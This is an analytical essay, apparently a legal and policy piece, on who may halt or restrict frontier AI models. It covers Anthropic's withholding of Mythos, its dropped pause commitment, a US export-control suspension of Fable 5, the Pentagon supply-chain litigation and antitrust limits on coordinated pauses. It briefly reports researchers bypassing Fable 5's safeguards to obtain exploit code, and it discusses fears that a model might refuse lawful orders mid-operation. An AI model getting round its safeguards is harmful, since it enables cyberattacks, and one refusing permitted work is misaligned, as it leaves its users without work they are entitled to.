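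Other critics doubted the company's motives or its conduct. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. The same report says agencies were asking for access to the model, so at least some officials took its abilities seriously. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, argues that launch partners had the model well before 7 April, and that Anthropic therefore published a risk discussion later than its own policy required. Whether Anthropic was late depends on whether access for a few partners counts as a public deployment, and Anthropic interprets its own policy.

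Restrictions on access to a model can also fail. The Next Web reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. A mandate alone would not have prevented the breach, but a public body could have required security standards before granting one.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic dropped a more general promise to hold back six weeks before it withheld Mythos Preview. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability and it could not provide the stricter safeguards required at that level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

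Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the change that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. The federal government had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

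Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic kept some commitments that apply when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, but how rivals could lawfully arrange that remains an open question.

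The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, raises a different problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had crossed one. Removing those consequences may make its reports more candid, but so would having someone else make that judgement.

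The competitive argument is serious and would apply to any company that paused alone. But it relies on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the field, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that impartially. The company also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Some critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company had abandoned an earlier commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Outsiders had no practical way to do this, as was also the case with the changes of May 2025.

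### Who can end a unilateral pause?

A company that imposes a restriction on itself can normally lift it too. The 24-hour delay in February ended when Anthropic's own reviewers were satisfied. Anthropic set no end date for the restriction on Mythos Preview, but said in April that it wanted to release models of that class widely once it had new safeguards.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with new safeguards. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had helped to test them. But an outsider could not tell from the two announcements what had changed between them, and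 Anthropic decided when the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI's restriction of its GPT-5.6 model later that month was less clearly unilateral. OpenAI said on 26 June that it would begin with a preview for selected partners, after a request from the Trump administration (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government approved the partners, and OpenAI expected to widen access in the coming weeks. A company is free to agree to such a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival to withdraw two models, so it had reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

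### Did a government order the suspension of Claude Fable 5?

Yes, though the order did not require everything Anthropic did. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block requests in areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic switched both off for all customers three days after releasing them.

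Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the directive came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

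The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic said in a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off Americans as well. A company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

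The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued that the lapse was minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Officials took it far more seriously because, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model.

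The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that officials had asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the flaw, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers can try to repeat its comparison. The officials' account is harder to check because it comes mostly from anonymous sources and Anthropic says the directive gave no specifics.

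The Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

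In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive also qualifies Just Security's claim in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. Two months later, the US government found a legal tool that could in practice take a model off the market, even though the directive applied only to foreign nationals.

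Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed its legitimacy. It said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet those standards. Its chief executive, Amodei, had set out a version of that process in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes compulsory outside testing for the most powerful models. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

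Such a process would also have made clear what the government was approving. In a post quoted by GovCon Wire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An official might describe a licensing system that way, but Congress had not created one for AI models. The next developer can learn little about the standard it will have to meet from an approval negotiated over two and a half weeks.

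### When a deployer wants to stop

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it overnight. A deployer that chooses to stop using a model has more control than they did. It usually doesn't need the developer's permission, because buying access to a model rarely obliges the buyer to use it. The deployer may still owe the fees.

A firm's obligations to its own customers can be more difficult. Suppose a firm uses a model to sort claims for several insurers and notices that it is rejecting valid ones. If the firm has promised the insurers continuous service, switching the model off may breach its contracts, even if doing so is prudent. A well-drafted contract would let the firm suspend the model on reasonable suspicion of harm, set a deadline for telling the insurers, and provide for staff to sort claims by hand while the model is off. Developers often reserve a similar right to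 suspend customers who break their terms of use.

A deployer also has to know where the model is running. After the Fable 5 order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect connections, such as internal tools that automatically switch to the newest model, and to record when they cut off access. A hurried replacement can cause a new safety problem. The firm warned companies to check a substitute model against their policies and customer commitments before sending work to it.

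In the European Union, some of these voluntary halts will become compulsory. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that a system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. It can suspend use without the authority's permission and without first proving the danger. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

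This duty, like the Act's others on high-risk uses, starts on 2 December 2027, or later for AI in certain regulated products. Other laws may apply sooner. For example, discrimination law may already require an employer to stop using a hiring tool that seems to reject disabled applicants.

### Who inside the firm can order a halt?

A company's freedom to withhold its model doesn't give every employee the authority to withhold it. Under ordinary company law, the board has general authority over the business and delegates much of it to executives. Directors who forgo revenue for safety have some legal protection, because courts are reluctant to second-guess honest and informed business decisions. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most to forgo revenue because the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's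 stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects.

The safety and security committee, a group of directors at OpenAI's non-profit parent, can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee when they allowed the company to restructure in October 2025. Because public officials negotiated this power, OpenAI's management cannot simply rewrite it as a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. The committee still decides for itself when to use it.

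Deployers need someone with similar authority closer to daily operations. Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require them to assign human oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that appoints a nurse to oversee a diagnostic system, but makes her ask the finance director before switching it off, would struggle to show that she has the necessary authority.

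Employees who lack the power to stop a model can still report a danger, and the law protects some of them. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

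These rules leave out many people and many dangers. A salesperson who overhears that the company has ignored a test result is not in the protected group, although California's general whistleblower law may help her if she reports a suspected breach of the law. The rules also set a high threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects a wider range of workers. It also allows them to go to the press in some cases, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

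Both regimes protect people who pass on information, but neither gives an employee the company's power to act on it. SB 53 protects a safety researcher in California from retaliation for telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, but not for locking the sales team out of the model, even if she is right about the danger.

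## Can a developer's safety limits bind a government that buys its model?

A developer's safety limits can bind a government that agrees to them. A developer that is free to withhold its model can also sell it on conditions, and a government department that signs the contract accepts those conditions much as any other customer does. The developer's authority comes entirely from that agreement, so it has no further say if the government rejects the terms and buys from someone else.

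In 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift two limits on the military's use of Claude. This went further than buying from another supplier. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

### How the agreement broke down

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Officials had already vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

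Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the Department asked Claude to do and could not alter a model or switch it off once the Department had it.

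In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department insisted that it and its contractors be free to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI made surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic knows more than most buyers about how reliable Claude is, so its first reason deserves some deference. The second is a judgement about what the law should forbid, and building Claude gives the company no special standing to make it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department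 move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Around this time an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor that the Department took as questioning Claude's role in a military operation. Drawing on media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

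Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, the Department would treat Claude as a danger to the military and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, it might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

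Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation in a post that also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

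### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The Department relied on two statutes at once. Both let officials keep a supplier out of sensitive procurement, but they define the risk differently.

In 2010 Congress worried that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law it passed, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or degrade it.

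Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Secretary must also notify Congress. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The power covers purchases for certain sensitive systems and doesn't extend to other agencies or to contractors' unrelated business.

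Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The record did not show what less intrusive measures the Department had considered.

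She also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and by denying it notice and a chance to respond. She rejected a claim that Trump's directive breached the separation of powers. Her permanent injunction covers the § 3252 designation and the related measures.

**41 U.S.C. § 4713**, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives executive agencies in general the power to exclude suppliers. Suppliers challenge exclusion orders directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is why Anthropic needed two lawsuits. The statute defines the risk as one that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

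The D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's order on 25 September by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that "any person" includes a domestic company that is not an adversary. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how Claude functions. Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that motive did not matter under the statute.

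The majority then asked whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The Department feared that Claude might refuse during active operations and that people could die as a result. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

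That evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. The complaint about the operation was a single remark, and it was unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence.

However, Lin's findings about access do not answer the majority's better argument, which is that a model can refuse an order because of its training even if its developer can no longer access it. The Department reduces that risk by testing each version before using it, but no test covers every situation in a war. Yet the argument applies to every supplier, since they all train their models, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. Anthropic differed from the other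 suppliers in that it had openly insisted on limits.

### The dissent and the case for a narrower reading

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe explains that she thought § 4713 required the same malicious intent as § 3252, so on her reading neither would cover Anthropic. She had signalled this view at the hearing in May, where she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

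The statute's text offers some support for both sides. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which favours Henderson. But in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "adversary", and "manipulate" where it had "subvert", and judges usually assume that different wording has a different meaning. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

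The majority's reading is very broad. It would cover a lorry manufacturer that fits a speed limiter, because the limiter controls how the lorry operates and the Army might one day need to drive faster. To avoid exclusion, the manufacturer would have to rely on the statute's other conditions, which require that the exclusion be necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure be available. Those conditions protect suppliers only if courts examine closely whether they are met, and the majority accepted the Department's view that no less intrusive measure was available.

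The majority also excused a failure to follow the statute's procedure. Section 4713 ordinarily gives a supplier notice and 30 days to argue against its exclusion, although an agency can postpone the notice in an urgent case. Anthropic got neither beforehand. The majority called this harmless because a reply would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In her case, Lin considered the missing notice harmful because Anthropic could have corrected the Department's mistaken belief that the company could access deployed models. The majority's approach gives suppliers the least protection when the official has already made up his mind.

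### Was the government punishing speech?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The US Constitution forbids officials from retaliating against a company for criticising them, even though it does not entitle any company to a government contract.

Lin asked what the Department would have done if Anthropic had refused the same terms privately. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk, but she did not believe this. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials first raised the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

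The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term prompted the order and that the company's public advocacy played no part. The two courts disagree partly because Lin had to judge the posts by Trump and Hegseth as well as a formal determination, while the appeals court had only the § 4713 determination before it. But the Department defended that determination, too, largely with Michael's memo, which contains explicit complaints about the press. Anthropic's refusal was clearly one cause, but the conclusion that its public statements played no part is harder to accept.

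### What the courts left open

Neither court held that a safety limit is invalid once the government has accepted it in a contract. The courts also did not decide whether Claude is fit to control weapons or whether Anthropic chose the right limits. The Department never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government could compel a developer to supply a model without its safety terms. That question may matter more to developers than the one the courts decided, since a company can survive losing a customer but might have no lawful way to refuse an order to supply.

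Lin did not need to decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. The D.C. Circuit treated the two statutes as different and did not reject her interpretation of § 3252, so both results can stand.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question. That claim is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover almost any supplier.

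The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and courts rarely grant such requests.

The § 4713 order remains in force until the court rules. On the same day as Morse's article, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company forbids weapons development, but RedState reports that the company had allowed Claude to be used for weapons development.

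### Should a supplier have any say over military operations?

The government's main political argument is that voters choose who commands the armed forces but do not choose Anthropic's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this argument in a statement the institute published. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

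This is a serious objection to some kinds of limit. According to Michael, Anthropic's negotiators told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The offer would have made the limits more flexible, but an Anthropic employee would have had to approve or refuse a particular operation, perhaps while people were under fire. No elected official would have chosen that employee, who would have known little about the operation.

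A fixed term that both sides sign in advance is different because the Department knows what it is getting and can plan around the gap, for instance by using another company's model for weapons. Elected officials have agreed, through the people who sign contracts for them, not to use this product for two purposes. They still decide how to fight, just as they would if a supplier refused to sell them explosives for use in landmines.

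Contract terms also give a supplier little control over a government. When a federal agency breaks a contract, American courts generally award the supplier money and do not order the agency to stop. Anthropic might never have discovered a breach, because it could not see the Department's prompts. Calling such a term a veto therefore overstates the supplier's power. A refusal trained into the model comes closer to a veto, because it takes effect without action by a court or the developer. A military buyer therefore has good reason to demand that developers disclose trained refusals and let it test for them before it depends on the model.

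The argument from democratic control also depends on the assumption that Hegseth's Department speaks for the electorate, but voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that make a use lawful or unlawful. Under an "all lawful uses" standard, executive branch lawyers would often be the first to decide what those laws permit, and much military and intelligence work is secret. If Congress had debated AI surveillance and authorised it, Anthropic would have much less reason to describe its own limit as a defence of democratic values, though it could still decline to take part.

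### Refusing to buy and penalising the seller

Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It can choose a supplier with fewer conditions without first making a finding of danger. Anthropic is likewise free to turn down a customer. If the Department had let the agreement lapse and moved to a competitor, Anthropic would have had little to complain about.

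The Department also has a reasonable interest in what its contractors use. If a weapons manufacturer builds Claude into a targeting system, the Department becomes subject to Anthropic's limits without buying from Anthropic. Telling contractors to keep Claude out of work for the Department prevents this. The § 4713 order works roughly this way. According to a guide for contractors on Mondaq, they must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs it in writing, and the duty applies to work under the contract. A missile manufacturer can normally keep using Claude in its unrelated commercial business.

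Hegseth's February post forbade military contractors to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Banning contractors from using Claude for tasks such as scheduling staff holidays does not make weapons more reliable, and neither does Trump's order to agencies with no part in national defence. The two measures cost Anthropic business and warned other suppliers. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

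The D.C. Circuit weighed that harm differently in April, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 order during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war. Anthropic survived and went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, although Lin's injunctions had blocked the widest measures since March. A smaller developer might have collapsed before it could win an injunction.

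One way to tell a purchasing rule from a penalty is to ask whether the government would impose the measure on a supplier that nobody was angry with. A clause would pass this test if it barred contractors from using, in the Department's work, any software whose terms forbid lawful military uses. It would apply to every supplier and meet Michael's concern about weapons developers without labelling any company a security threat. Hegseth's January memo already came close to such a rule. The § 4713 order has similar practical effects on defence contracts, but it singles out one company and attaches a label that the government has normally reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

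National Law Review points out that the D.C. Circuit's interpretation could let the government use the statute against any domestic supplier, not only Anthropic, if the supplier's restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A developer considering a safety limit now has to account for both the loss of one contract and the possibility that its other customers will be told to remove its products. Some will decide against the limit. Others will keep it without disclosing it, which would leave the military knowing less about what it buys.

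### When one executive's refusal is the safeguard

Even people who admire Anthropic's refusal have reason to worry about relying on it. The limit on surveillance protected Americans only in the Department's dealings with Anthropic, and only while Amodei and his board were willing to lose money over it. Amodei or a successor could drop the limit, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and the people whose messages the government might read would have no right to object.

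The Department could also buy from another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater". Americans outside the two companies could not judge which supplier's terms protected them better, and they had no part in choosing either supplier.

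None of this obliged Anthropic to sign. A company that believes its product will help violate people's rights has a good reason not to supply it, even if a competitor will. But its refusal gives those people no enforceable right. A statute restricting AI surveillance would bind the Department whichever model it used, and anyone the Department unlawfully watched could rely on the statute in court. Only legislators can settle Amodei's complaint that existing law was not written for this technology.

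## May rival developers agree to slow down without government permission?

Rival developers may discuss dangers and share safety research without permission, but a binding agreement to slow down could well break American antitrust law. Unlike a developer that pauses alone, rivals who agree to pause deprive their customers of the competition between them.

Developers still have a reason to want such promises. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. By June 2026, Anthropic was saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pacing agreement would let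 each company hold the others to their promises, but antitrust enforcers look for that kind of arrangement.

### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw most business contracts, so the Supreme Court has long held that it forbids only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement, so a company that slows down entirely on its own cannot commit one.

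Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. If two developers jointly built a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and agreed not to license it to anyone else for a year, a court would ask how much the restriction limits competition and whether the companies would have built the filter without it. If the same developers agreed to raise their subscription prices, the court would find the agreement illegal without asking either question.

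Agreements to limit output normally fall under the per se rule, and Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a pacing agreement once a court classifies it as a "naked" restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict production. The firm expects a court to be much friendlier to developers who invest jointly in safety research and set their own timelines, an arrangement that is safer because it includes no agreement to slow down.

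The Justice Department can prosecute per se antitrust violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers who prove a loss can recover three times its amount, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases whatever the federal government's position.

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have trouble defending a pause on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the Court rejected any defence that assumed "competition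 itself is unreasonable".

Developers who want to slow down together could try to show that a pause would give customers a better product, which is a benefit that the rule of reason recognises. But their real reason is that racing is dangerous, and that is hard to explain to a judge without saying that competition is the problem.

A good cause didn't protect the lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), who represented poor defendants in Washington and refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held their boycott illegal per se, even though it was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones had produced better representation.

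*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) is a better precedent for developers. Private associations write many American safety codes, and the Supreme Court accepted that these codes can help competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps out members' commercial bias. The defendant lost because steel producers had packed an association's meeting to keep a rival's plastic pipe out of the electrical code. A pacing agreement that sets a test for every model to pass looks more like an electrical code than a ban on discussing fees. The comparison is weaker if the agreement caps computing power or fixes release dates, because an electrical code doesn't limit how many houses can be built.

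Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with the engineers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. That is possible, but a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. Developers would have to persuade a court that the much larger scale of the danger changes the law.

### Four designs for a coordinated pause

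The most detailed proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), starts with testing models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been analysed and the models meet a safety threshold.

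Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar" or say how dangerous a model must be to fail. Both definitions matter legally as well as technically, because they determine how much of the industry's output one failed test would stop. The proposal has four versions, each with different legal exposure.

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and the public presses them to stop when the results are bad. Alaga and Schuett consider this the most feasible version and the least desirable, since nobody enforces it and a single developer that carries on might cause severe harm. The legal risk is low because each company decides for itself, but a court can infer an agreement from conduct. If four developers paused in the same week after their chief executives had exchanged assurances, a jury might conclude that they had agreed to pause. Pausing at the same time would not be enough,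 because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone does not establish a conspiracy.

In the second version, developers sign a pausing agreement. They promise one another to commission outside tests, report failures and stop work. An arbitrator settles disputes, and a developer that breaks the agreement pays a penalty. Felstead sees a serious risk that a court would hold such an agreement illegal per se.

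Alaga and Schuett suggest a variation in which each developer makes its promise to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Their optimism seems misplaced, because the engineers' ban on discussing fees was also a membership rule, and the Supreme Court readily treated it as an agreement among the members.

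The third version relies on a mutual auditor. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tests everyone's models, tells all the developers when one fails, and decides when they may resume. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement because the rivals make no promises to each other. However, one company's failed test still halts another company's work.

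Courts can also treat separate contracts as a single agreement when each party signs relying on the others to sign. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same demands, in letters that named all eight. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had agreed among themselves, since each knew the plan needed the others to take part. AI developers would be in much the same position, because Alaga and Schuett themselves expect that developers might accept an auditor with this much power only if their main competitors also took part.

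An auditor with published thresholds and no stake in the outcome would strengthen the developers' case under the rule of reason, as *Allied Tube* suggests. Several competing auditors would weaken it. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who had fallen behind might then want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a court would see that as commercial bias.

Under required pausing, developers must by law test their models and stop when one fails, and a regulator decides when they may resume. Felstead says this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with anyone. Companies could still face antitrust claims if they privately agreed to do more than the law required.

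An effective pause needs commitments, notification, verification and consequences for anyone who defects. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Developers can't avoid this problem through better drafting, because the designs a lawyer would most readily approve are also the easiest for a competitor to abandon.

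### Amodei's request for a waiver

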